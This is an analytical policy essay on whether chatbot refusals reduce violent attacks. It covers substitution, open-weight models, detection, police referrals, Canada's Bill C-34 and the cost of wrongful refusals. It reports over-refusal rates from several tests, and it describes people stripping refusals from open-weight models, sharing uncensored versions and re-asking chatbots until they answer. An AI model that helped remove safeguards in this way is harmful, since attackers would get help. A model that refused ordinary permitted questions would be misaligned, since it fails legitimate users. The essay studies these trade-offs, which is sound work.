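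The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because chatbots tend to refuse the same things. In the July test, the models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning knives or getting hold of guns. If half of all requests were of each kind, all five chatbots would refuse 33% of users asking about explosives and 0.4% of the rest, or 17% overall. Multiplying together five average refusal rates of about 57% would wrongly give 6%.

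Because chatbots tend to refuse the same requests, refusals protect more than multiplying their individual refusal rates would suggest, but nearly all of that protection is against bombs. In three of the five known cases, the attacker had a knife or a gun, and at least one chatbot would almost certainly have answered.

Some chatbots also run on the same underlying model. Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as just a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, meaning a product that passes users' messages to another company's model. If so, an attacker who tries both is less likely to get an answer than if the two were independent. However, people can learn from each refusal how to ask the next chatbot, which can improve their chances.

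The calculation also assumes that the user tries all five chatbots, which many people won't. In Kireyev's chat logs, most people who wrote again after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request to the same chatbot, although the logs couldn't record which users had opened another one. Suppose that half of refused users try all five, including the weak one, and the other half try only one, picked at random. About 40% of all refused users would then get only refusals, compared with 7% if everyone tried all five.

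A determined attacker probably belongs to the half who keep trying. Opening five free chatbots takes a few minutes, and newspapers have reported which ones refused least, though such rankings go out of date within months. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted with terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 different tools. Attackers clearly don't all use the same chatbot, but the count doesn't show whether any of them switched after a refusal. The count is also broader than the list of five attacks described earlier, since it links AI to more than 70 deaths and those attacks killed ten people besides the attackers.

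### One company's refusals and everyone's

A company could argue that its refusals are pointless as long as its competitors answer. The strength of that argument depends on how many of them do. The table again assumes that the chatbots' responses are independent of each other and that the user tries all five.

| How often each of the other four refuses | Users who meet only refusals if the fifth refuses 10% of the time | Users who meet only refusals if the fifth refuses 90% of the time |
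|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 6.6% | 59% |

If the other four usually help, the company is nearly right, because switching from lax to strict affects fewer than one persistent user in 10,000. If the other four usually refuse, the same switch affects about half of persistent users. Each company's refusals make the others' more effective. Five companies that each judged their own policy in isolation could therefore all conclude that refusing is useless, even though refusing together would leave 59% of these users without an answer.

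The current situation falls between these extremes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives nine companies overall grades from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover risk assessment, governance and similar practices rather than refusals, but their order partly matches the July test, in which Claude was among the safest models and Mistral's two were among the least safe.

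Governments have done little to hold companies with weaker safeguards to a common standard for this kind of request. According to Hadley, the American government's testing agreements with the main AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

Even a company whose competitors all answer has some reason to refuse. Its refusals still have their full effect on users who try nothing else, and a company with hundreds of millions of users probably has many more such users than a small rival. A competitor's chatbot may also give a wrong answer. CCDH's results don't show how often this happens, because the researchers scored what the chatbots offered and didn't test whether it would have worked.

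So the claim that one company's refusal is pointless is too strong. It is closest to true for simple requests from persistent people, because almost any chatbot's answer is good enough and at least one usually gives it. It is much less convincing for difficult requests that most companies' models refuse, and for people who don't look further.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Even if all the companies agreed, people could still use open-weight models. Developers train many of these models to refuse, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was among the safest in the July test, along with Claude. But people can download a model and alter it so that it no longer refuses. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that one of Meta's small models scored 97 out of 100 on the terrorism benchmark before such a change and about 3 afterwards.

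The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a longer lag on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months), perhaps because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions.

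On any of these estimates, the best open-weight model of December 2026 is more capable than the mid-2025 chatbots that beginners used in the laboratory trial. An attacker who could run it without refusals would have a very good substitute, but few individuals could run it. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Hadley says nobody could run a model of this size on ordinary home hardware.

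The models a person can run at home are much smaller and less capable. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says a laptop costing about $400 can now run a model without refusals. Removing a model's refusals used to take a senior specialist, but many people now share versions that someone else has already altered. NPR counted over 6,000 models altered by one popular method on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism later found more than 29,000 collections of files there that advertised uncensored or unprotected models, but it used a broader definition, so the two counts can't be compared to measure growth.

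Hadley argues that a leading open-weight model without refusals would be close to an ideal terrorist technology because it would be cheap, simple to use and hard to detect. He is responding to researchers who expect AI to change little because they think terrorists prefer familiar, accessible tools. His description fits small models better than leading ones, which are neither cheap nor simple to run. But he points out that someone could host a large model with its refusals removed as an online service in a country with lax rules, so users would need only an account.

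A small model may still be good enough for many attackers. One could easily have answered the questions asked shortly before the Florida State University shooting. For a complicated plan, a weaker model is likely to make more mistakes, and altering a model to stop it refusing can make its other answers worse. A refusal by a leading closed chatbot therefore still deprives a lone attacker with a complicated plan of some help, but that loss will shrink as small models improve.

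Cybercriminals have already switched to uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies more than 11,000 of these models and describes criminals' increasing use of them to run malicious services. These criminals have the technical skills and can reuse the same set-up. A person planning one attack has less reason to make the effort and usually knows less about computers.

There is no good evidence that any violent attacker has done the same. Public accounts of four of the five known attacks name ChatGPT, and the account of the fifth, the Palm Springs bombing, doesn't say which chatbot the bomber used. Tech Against Terrorism found no sign of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. The closest thing to a case is someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a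 building in the United States. NPR attributes this account to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, and reports no confirmation. The person may have been boasting.

The lack of known cases may partly reflect how investigators learn about them. OpenAI can search its own records after an attack, as it did after the Florida State University shooting, but the developer of a downloaded model has no records to search, so the police would have to find the model on the attacker's computer. Police often seize attackers' computers, so frequent use by attackers would probably have come to light by now, but occasional use could easily have gone unnoticed. A simpler explanation is that attackers haven't needed open-weight models because the ordinary chatbots they already used gave them enough help.

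## Discouragement, detection and reports to the police

Even if a refused attacker can find the same facts elsewhere, the refusal may prevent harm in other ways. A chatbot that refuses may withhold praise and attention, and it may try to talk the user out of violence. The user's request also gives the company a warning that it can pass to the police. Any of these effects could undermine the fourth premise of the substitution argument, which is that a refusal does nothing except withhold information.

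### What threat assessors say about encouragement

Threat assessment professionals judge whether someone who has alarmed other people is likely to attack, and look for ways to prevent it. Several who spoke to Mother Jones think chatbots give such people more than facts. Ringrose, the Vancouver practitioner, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for the process in which vulnerable people who want validation for their feelings now get it from the same chatbot that helps them plan. The specialist with psychiatric expertise said that chatbots mirror back details from what a person writes, which keeps the conversation going and can feed a delusion. A Pittsburgh man who admitted stalking and threatening 11 women had used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking, according to court documents.

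If these professionals are right, the same facts are more dangerous when they come from a chatbot than from a web page. **Hs** would then be lower than **Hc** if the substitute were a list of search results, even an equally informative one, because search results don't flatter the user. But another chatbot might flatter the user just as much, and members of an extremist forum might be more encouraging than a chatbot.

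The evidence for this comes from the magazine's interviews with five threat assessment leaders, most of them anonymous, about confidential cases. In the half-dozen cases that one of them described, investigators found the chats only after opening an inquiry for other reasons, so the people involved had already alarmed somebody. People fixated on violence may also look for agreement wherever they can get it, in which case the flattering chats are a result of the fixation. The practitioners' account is plausible, but we can't use interviews to measure how many attacks encouragement causes.

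A chatbot could refuse a question about tactics and still encourage the user by agreeing that their classmates deserve to suffer. Training it to withhold dangerous facts won't prevent this by itself. In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about the wider problem, demanding that they reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Inside Investigator.

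### Whether a chatbot can talk someone out of violence

No published study seems to have measured whether talking to a chatbot makes anyone less likely to commit violence. Such a study would be hard to run, because few people plan attacks and researchers who found anyone doing so would have to intervene.

The closest evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and they were arguing about facts. A teenager who wants to kill classmates may hold no false belief that a chatbot could correct. The effect also came from several rounds of argument tailored to each person, which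 a two-sentence refusal doesn't provide.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up gradually, and then to refuse, calm the user down and suggest sources of support. In long simulated conversations about harming others, safe responses improved by 16%. In tests that spanned several conversations, they improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20 safe responses in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 91. Because the conversations were simulated, the results can't show whether a real person's intentions changed.

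Discouragement could also backfire, since an angry person may take a lecture as another insult, but nobody has measured whether this happens. Most of the chatbots in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test offered little discouragement.

### A warning that only the company can see

In the FBI's 2018 study of public shootings, 56% of the attackers had disclosed their intent to someone beforehand. When an attacker does this at school or on social media, a friend or a stranger can report it. Mother Jones points out that only the AI company can see most of what people write to a chatbot, so nobody else can report it.

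But the company usually knows little about the user beyond the chats. A classmate may know that someone has just lost a parent or bought a gun, or that the threats are a running joke. The Tumbler Ridge attacker left warning signs in several places. She allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. A threat assessment team that had both the game and the chats would have been much better able to judge the threat than OpenAI or Roblox alone.

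A company can flag a conversation in which its chatbot answered every question. Detection is therefore not strictly an effect of refusing, and the fourth premise could be true even if detection saved many lives. But refusals may affect how much evidence the company gets. Users who try again after a refusal give it more evidence of what they want, but users who get answers may stay longer and reveal more. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

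### From a flagged conversation to a police referral

OpenAI published an outline of its procedure in April 2026:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns over time.
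3. The reviewers dismiss the case as low risk, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for more detailed review.
4. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
5. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
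6. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The company doesn't say how many conversations reach each stage or how many attackers the systems miss, so it's impossible to judge how well this works.

According to The Decoder, the threshold for a police referral in June 2025 was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". About a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but managers decided against it.

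That decision may well have followed the rule, since the attack came eight months later and so was not imminent in the ordinary sense. But the rule was badly suited to people who plan slowly. Someone who prepares for months may pose no imminent risk until the last few days, and by then may have stopped talking to the chatbot.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), said that several months earlier the company had loosened its criteria for calling the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

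The rule still includes the word "imminent", so a lot depends on how reviewers interpret it. OpenAI has said that the new criteria would catch an attacker whose name is now widely known, but that is easy to say in hindsight. We would learn more from how many other accounts the criteria catch, and how many of those people turn out to be dangerous. OpenAI's wording has also changed slightly, from saying in August 2025 that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police to saying by April 2026 that it does notify them.

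In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. They could help in a case like the one at Florida State University, where the warning signs were in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, which protects privacy, but they could expire before someone who plans slowly carries out an attack.

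### Laws on intervention and reporting

Four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. This rule would cut short some long conversations that might have calmed the user. That seems acceptable, because there's no evidence yet that chatbots can calm a would-be attacker, and a trained person can ask questions and send help.

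The bill's sections on chatbots don't require companies to call the police. A company would have to describe its criteria for notifying them, "if any", and state how many times it had done so. It could still comply if it detected an intention to kill, interrupted the chat and told nobody. However, the new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

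The bill would also require companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content. The definition of harmful content includes training or expertise for attacks with a political, religious or ideological purpose, but for other violence it covers only content that actively encourages or threatens it. So technical advice to a school shooter with no ideology seems to fall outside the definition unless it comes with encouragement. That would be an odd gap, given the attack that prompted the bill.

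MPs may still change the bill, and committee hearings were continuing at the start of December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). Much of the debate concerns a social media ban for children under 16. The bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

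The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to report. It requires a company that hosts users' content to inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life. Lawmakers wrote this rule for services such as social networks, and it is less clear whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm. This would help with some suicidal attackers but doesn't address threats to other people.

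### When the user goes where nobody is watching

A refusal could do harm if it drives an attacker away from a company that would have alerted the police. A user who has been refused still has an account, so the company can read the next message, connect it with earlier ones and make a report. If the company bans the user, it can still send the old conversations to the police, but it won't see how the plan develops unless it catches the user coming back.

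Suppose that a refusal makes 10% of attackers leave for an unmonitored service, and that the company would otherwise have helped the police stop 5% of those who left. The police would then lose the chance to stop one attacker in 200 (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). Both figures are invented to illustrate that the loss is small unless many people leave and monitoring works very well. Kireyev's chat logs suggest that a refusal makes users at most somewhat more likely to stop writing. Some of those who leave will go to another company that also monitors chats. The worst case is that they run an open-weight model at home, but no violent attacker is known to have done so.

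A ban without a police referral is harder to defend, because the company has judged someone too dangerous to keep as a customer but tells no one else. The Canadian law enforcement source who criticised the Tumbler Ridge ban told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk. The ban also reduced what OpenAI knew about the attacker, since it didn't find her second account until after the attack. A ban can still be worthwhile if the chatbot can't be trusted to keep refusing, as seems to have been true in her case, but the company then has a strong reason to review the case for a police referral at the same time.

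If a chatbot refuses to help a suspicious user but the company leaves the account open, the company can still see most of what it would have seen had the chatbot kept answering. Continuing to answer just to keep watching would be reckless, because the user would certainly get help, while stopping an attack would depend on reviewers and police acting in time.

Publicity about police referrals could also change what attackers do. In the rational-choice model of crime, it makes asking a monitored chatbot for help riskier, so some people will never ask. Those who would have had trouble finding help elsewhere may be worse prepared. The more skilled ones will use a private model, and the chatbot company will never see their warning signs. More than 9 million people already use ChatGPT under business plans that OpenAI ordinarily doesn't monitor, according to Mother Jones.

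### False alarms, privacy and police who fail to act

False alarms are the most serious practical objection to reporting, because would-be attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users are planning an attack, and an automated system flags 90% of them but wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. It would produce 900 correct flags and about 80,000 wrong ones, so roughly 99 in 100 flags would be for people who aren't planning an attack.

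Human review helps a great deal but creates a trade-off:

| Reviewers' approach | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: keep 80% of correct flags, dismiss 99% of wrong ones | 720 | 800 | 47% |
| Loose: keep 90% of correct flags, dismiss 95% of wrong ones | 810 | 4,000 | 17% |

The looser approach catches 90 more attackers but also reports 3,200 more harmless people to the police. These numbers are illustrative, and real reviewers may be much worse at telling the two groups apart. Fortune (2026) notes that even trained mental health professionals find violence hard to predict, and that neither AI systems nor content moderators are clinicians.

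In its 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, the California Supreme Court required therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Fortune considers whether AI companies should have a similar duty. An AI platform would have to apply it to hundreds of millions of users, rather than a therapist's dozens of patients. The duty might also encourage companies to monitor less, because a company that never sees a threat can't be blamed for ignoring it. A law could avoid this by requiring monitoring as well, but that would further reduce privacy.

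A wrong report can harm the person it concerns. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI cited the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause individuals and families. People who fear their own violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot and lose whatever discouragement it offers. In August 2025, OpenAI told users that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because the conversations are so private. The distinction between self-harm and threats to others is hard to apply to would-be attackers who are also suicidal.

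Civil liberties groups object to the Canadian bill on similar grounds. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, published in the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that companies would have to scrutinise vast numbers of lawful chats, and would pass false alarms to the police to avoid penalties. He also worries that the police would get private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain. Neilson overstates the bill's requirements when he says companies would have to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police. The bill requires the chatbot to direct the user to those services, which doesn't involve sending anyone the chat. His concern about incentives is more convincing, since a company that reports too much would probably face less criticism than one that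 failed to report a user who then committed a massacre.

The government acknowledges some of this tension. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the constitutional rights the bill may affect, including freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to regulate chatbots but warn against putting reporting first, which they argue raises privacy problems and neglects how companies design their products. That is a good reason to improve refusals and reduce flattery as well, because a chatbot that never helps or encourages an attacker does some good even when nobody notices the warning signs.

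Even a correct report can prevent an attack only if the police respond well. Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism, told Mother Jones that officers have failed to react appropriately in many cases. Police may have no legal grounds to act against someone who has only typed fantasies, even if they already know the person, as they knew the attacker at Tumbler Ridge. German still thinks companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

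Some cases may call for someone other than the police. A threat assessment team can speak to a school or a family before deciding what to do, which makes a mistaken report less damaging. In rare cases of acute distress, OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. In April 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both features are meant for users who need support, and some of those users are future attackers.

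### What prosecutors asked for on December 3, 2026

Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to ten AI companies and platforms on December 3, 2026, asking for stronger safeguards against gun violence. They belong to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition co-chaired by the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, and the Columbus city attorney, Zach Klein. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) lists the recipients as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. The letters cite the Tumbler Ridge shooting and two suicides.

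The requests fall into five groups:

| Request | Does it concern refusals? |
|---|---|
| Block information that could facilitate gun violence, such as help with getting guns illegally | Yes |
| Switch to a lasting crisis response when a user shows violent or suicidal intent and an interest in guns | Partly: the chatbot stops helping and offers support |
| Have people review high-risk conversations about firearms | No |
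| Refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams | No |
| Publish firearms policies in one place and keep auditing the safeguards | Only indirectly |

The prosecutors complain that OpenAI's rules don't specifically mention firearms and that it has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. The company says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but this is a voluntary commitment that it can change. The prosecutors ask for meetings in their letters, which aren't binding.

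Blocking help with illegal guns would probably not have stopped the shootings at Florida State University or Tumbler Ridge, because both attackers already had access to guns. The crisis response is more relevant. *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) reports that the coalition wants this response to stay in place throughout the rest of a conversation. That would make it harder to get answers by asking again, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly did. To affect the Florida State University shooter, it would also have had to carry over between conversations.

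## A worked estimate of the harm a refusal prevents

Nobody has measured all the inputs to the formula for a refusal's impact, so the numbers in this example are illustrations. Set the expected harm if the chatbot helps (**Hc**) at 1, and suppose that refused attackers divide up like this:

| What they do | Share | Harm each still causes | Total harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a substitute | 80% | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
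| Go ahead without one | 15% | 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Give up | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| All | 100% | | 0.825 | 0.175 |

The refusal prevents 17.5% of the expected harm. Nearly half of that reduction comes from people whose substitute is slightly worse than the chatbot. People who give up account for more of the reduction than people who go ahead without help, although there are a third as many of them.

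The refusal would prevent nothing if everyone switched to an equally useful substitute. If the substitute left harm at 0.95 of its level without the refusal, the refusal would prevent 5% of the harm, or five deaths in every 100. That reduction is worth having, but it would be too small to notice in the statistics for such a rare crime.

Researchers have built similar models for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk into the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the rise. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. That advice applies even more to the 17.5% estimate, because the hacking models at least started from AI test scores.

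### Changing one input at a time

| Input | Range tried | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| **Hs**, harm with a substitute | 1.0 to 0.7 | 9.5% to 33.5% |
| **g**, share who give up (the others keep their proportions) | 0% to 20% | 13% to 31% |
| **s**, share who find a substitute (with **g** at 5%) | 95% to 50% | 14.5% to 23.5% |
| **H0**, harm without any such help | 1.0 to 0.4 | 13% to 22% |

The evidence puts rough limits on two of these inputs. **s** is probably high for people who persist, since Parler's users moved to similar sites and at least one chatbot answered every violent request in the late 2025 tests. **g** is probably above zero, judging by the research on crime and suicide. But 5% is a guess. Values of 1% or 15% would be about as easy to defend, and would give results of 14% and 26%.

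How well we know **Hs** depends on the attack. **Hs** is close to 1 for someone who needs one simple fact, but we can only guess its value for a complicated plan. We can also only guess **H0** for almost any attacker, but an error of 0.3 in it changes the answer by only 4.5 percentage points.

**Hs** could also exceed 1, for instance if a refused user found a forum whose members encouraged the attack. If **Hs** were about 1.12, the refusal would prevent no harm overall, even with 5% of attackers giving up.

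Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty. If every input takes its least favourable value in the table and nobody gives up, the refusal prevents no harm. Setting **Hs**, **g** and **H0** to their most favourable values raises the estimate to about 48%. The 17.5% estimate falls within that range, and there is no particular reason to think it the most likely value.

### Impulsive, wavering and skilled attackers

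The inputs vary with the person as well. These are guesses for three kinds of attacker, with the harm left in brackets:

| | Impulsive | Wavering | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a substitute | 50% (0.95) | 60% (0.85) | 95% (0.98) |
| Go ahead without one | 40% (0.85) | 20% (0.6) | 5% (0.95) |
| Give up | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Harm prevented | 18.5% | 37% | 2% |

The impulsive attacker already has a weapon and asks a simple question shortly before using it, as the Florida State University attacker did. This attacker has little time to search but doesn't need to learn much more. The wavering attacker is a lone, suicidal person with a complicated plan and no training. The skilled attacker resembles the Las Vegas soldier.

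Averaging these percentages would be a mistake because skilled attackers can do more damage. Suppose there are equal numbers of wavering and skilled attackers, and that with a chatbot's help each skilled attacker does five times as much harm as each wavering one. The simple average is about 20%, but refusals would prevent only 8% of the total harm.

The formula also misses some people, because it covers only those who ask and get refused. If chatbots reliably helped, some people who would otherwise never have tried might plan attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm from AI-enabled intrusions, counts such extra attempts separately from any rise in the success rate. It assumes that AI draws less skilled people towards the hardest targets, where most of them fail. If ready help increased the number of violent attackers by 10%, and each newcomer did half as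 much harm as the others, refusing would prevent about 21% of the harm instead of 17.5%.

### When refusals hold only part of the time

If a chatbot refuses 60% of attackers and each asks only once, the benefit falls from 17.5% to 10.5%. It falls much further if attackers can keep asking, because one useful answer may be enough.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them when developers' software connected to it directly, without added instructions, and to 99.53% on the consumer site, where standing instructions apply. If each user makes 20 attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance of failing, about 33% of users would never get harmful help at the lower rate, and 91% at the higher one. The benefit of refusing would then be about 6% at the lower rate and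 16% at the higher one.

Real attempts are not independent, because failures cluster in certain subjects and users learn from each refusal. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor came from questions about illegal drugs, and a smaller part came from targeted violence. On the other hand, Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and people who give up at the first refusal never find out that a later attempt would have worked.

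Chatbot safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety performance can degrade as a conversation goes on. This matters because people who plan for months are among those whom refusals might otherwise help to stop.

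### The break-even point for detection

A chatbot that helps an attacker might keep that person talking long enough for the company to notice and the police to act. The formula already includes police intervention in **Hc**, so this calculation isolates the effect of detection by setting the harm at 1 before anyone intervenes. If helping lets the police stop a share d of attacks, the remaining harm is 1 − d. If refusing ended all observation, the remaining harm would be 0.825. Refusing would then leave more harm than helping whenever d exceeded 17.5%.

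This comparison is unfair to refusals, because a refused user keeps the account and the company can go on watching it. If a share r of the detection survives a refusal, the harm after refusing is 0.825 × (1 − r × d), and the break-even point becomes 0.175 ÷ (1 − 0.825r):

| Detection that survives a refusal | Share of attacks that watching must stop before helping is better |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
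| Half | 30% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% |
| All | Helping is never better |

The 17.5% figure therefore fits a permanent ban with no police referral much better than a refusal. OpenAI is now introducing measures between the two. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A pause gives reviewers time to read what the user has already written, but they get no new ChatGPT messages from the user while it lasts.

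Nobody outside OpenAI can say how close d is to any of these values. The company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no baseline to measure this against. Calculating a detection rate requires the number of dangerous users as well as the number reported, and d also depends on how many referrals stopped an attack. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, but these requests came from the authorities, so they don't show how many dangerous users OpenAI found itself.

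There is reason to doubt that d is high, because a company can record a conversation without anyone reading it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

Detection sometimes works. In March 2026 a Florida man began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, the police arrested him in May, and he pleaded guilty in August, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. He had also been harassing her directly, and she had kept screenshots. The sheriff's office received two months of his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so its records don't show whether he kept writing because ChatGPT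 helped him or despite its refusals.

### What wrongful refusals cost other users

Novelists ask how a character might plan a crime, hunters ask about ammunition, and worried parents ask what a child's drawings might mean. Refusing them prevents no violence and may leave them without a useful answer.

The leading chatbots now very rarely refuse clearly harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without added instructions and 0.34% on the consumer site, where standing instructions apply. Among the recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate on the consumer site, at 1.54%. The standing instructions led Fable 5.1 to handle about 49 more of every 1,000 harmful requests safely and to wrongly refuse three or four more of every 1,000 harmless ones.

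Results in other subjects are similar. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of legitimate election questions, or about one in 300, and helped with 98.9% of permitted computer security requests.

These rates probably understate how often a novelist would be wrongly refused, because they come from tests that use clearly harmless requests. Tests that deliberately use alarming wording give far higher figures. *AOR-Bench* (2026) put harmless but suspicious-sounding spoken questions to AI models that process audio, and one of them, Qwen3-Omni, wrongly refused 48.8%. An ordinary user's questions are much milder on average, so neither kind of test gives the rate for real conversations about violence.

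Explaining a legitimate purpose can make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own computers, and found that stating legal authority could increase refusals. It also describes a similar result in cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation made refusals more common.

Some of OpenAI's new limits apply whatever the user's reason. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even if the detail is available elsewhere, and will not compare in detail how much harm they caused. It will still discuss warning signs and the effects on victims, so a worried parent loses little, but a historian or criminologist may lose quite a lot. Another rule is narrower. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT will answer more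 cautiously when a user's recent chats contain signs of possible violence. Most hunters would never notice that rule, but a teenage hunter may, because OpenAI plans to apply the stricter limits to under-18s even without such signs.

The harm a wrongful refusal does also depends on how good the substitutes are. If a search engine is as useful as a chatbot, a refused novelist loses only a few minutes, so anyone who thinks refusals are pointless because substitutes are excellent should also think they do little harm. The two effects don't cancel out, though, because a parent with a vague worry has less reason to keep looking than someone planning an attack, and may give up.

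*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested how people perceive different responses and found that flat refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. The type of response affected people's judgments far more than the user's intent did.

### Why rarity and severity pull in opposite directions

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about weapons or past attacks, and ten of them are planning an attack. With the chatbot's help, each of the ten has a 1% chance of killing five people, so the expected toll is 0.5 deaths. Refusing all ten prevents 17.5% of that, or 0.0875 deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value US government agencies use, the benefit is $875,000.

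| Rule | Harmless people refused | Cost per wrongful refusal at which the rule stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the ten, and 0.34% of everyone else | 3,400 | About $260 |
| Refuse everyone who asks | 999,990 | About 88 cents |

A selective rule easily passes this test, since few wrongful refusals cost anyone $260. A blanket rule probably fails it, because many people would pay more than 88 cents for a useful answer. If there were one attacker in a million instead of ten in a million, both thresholds would be a tenth as high.

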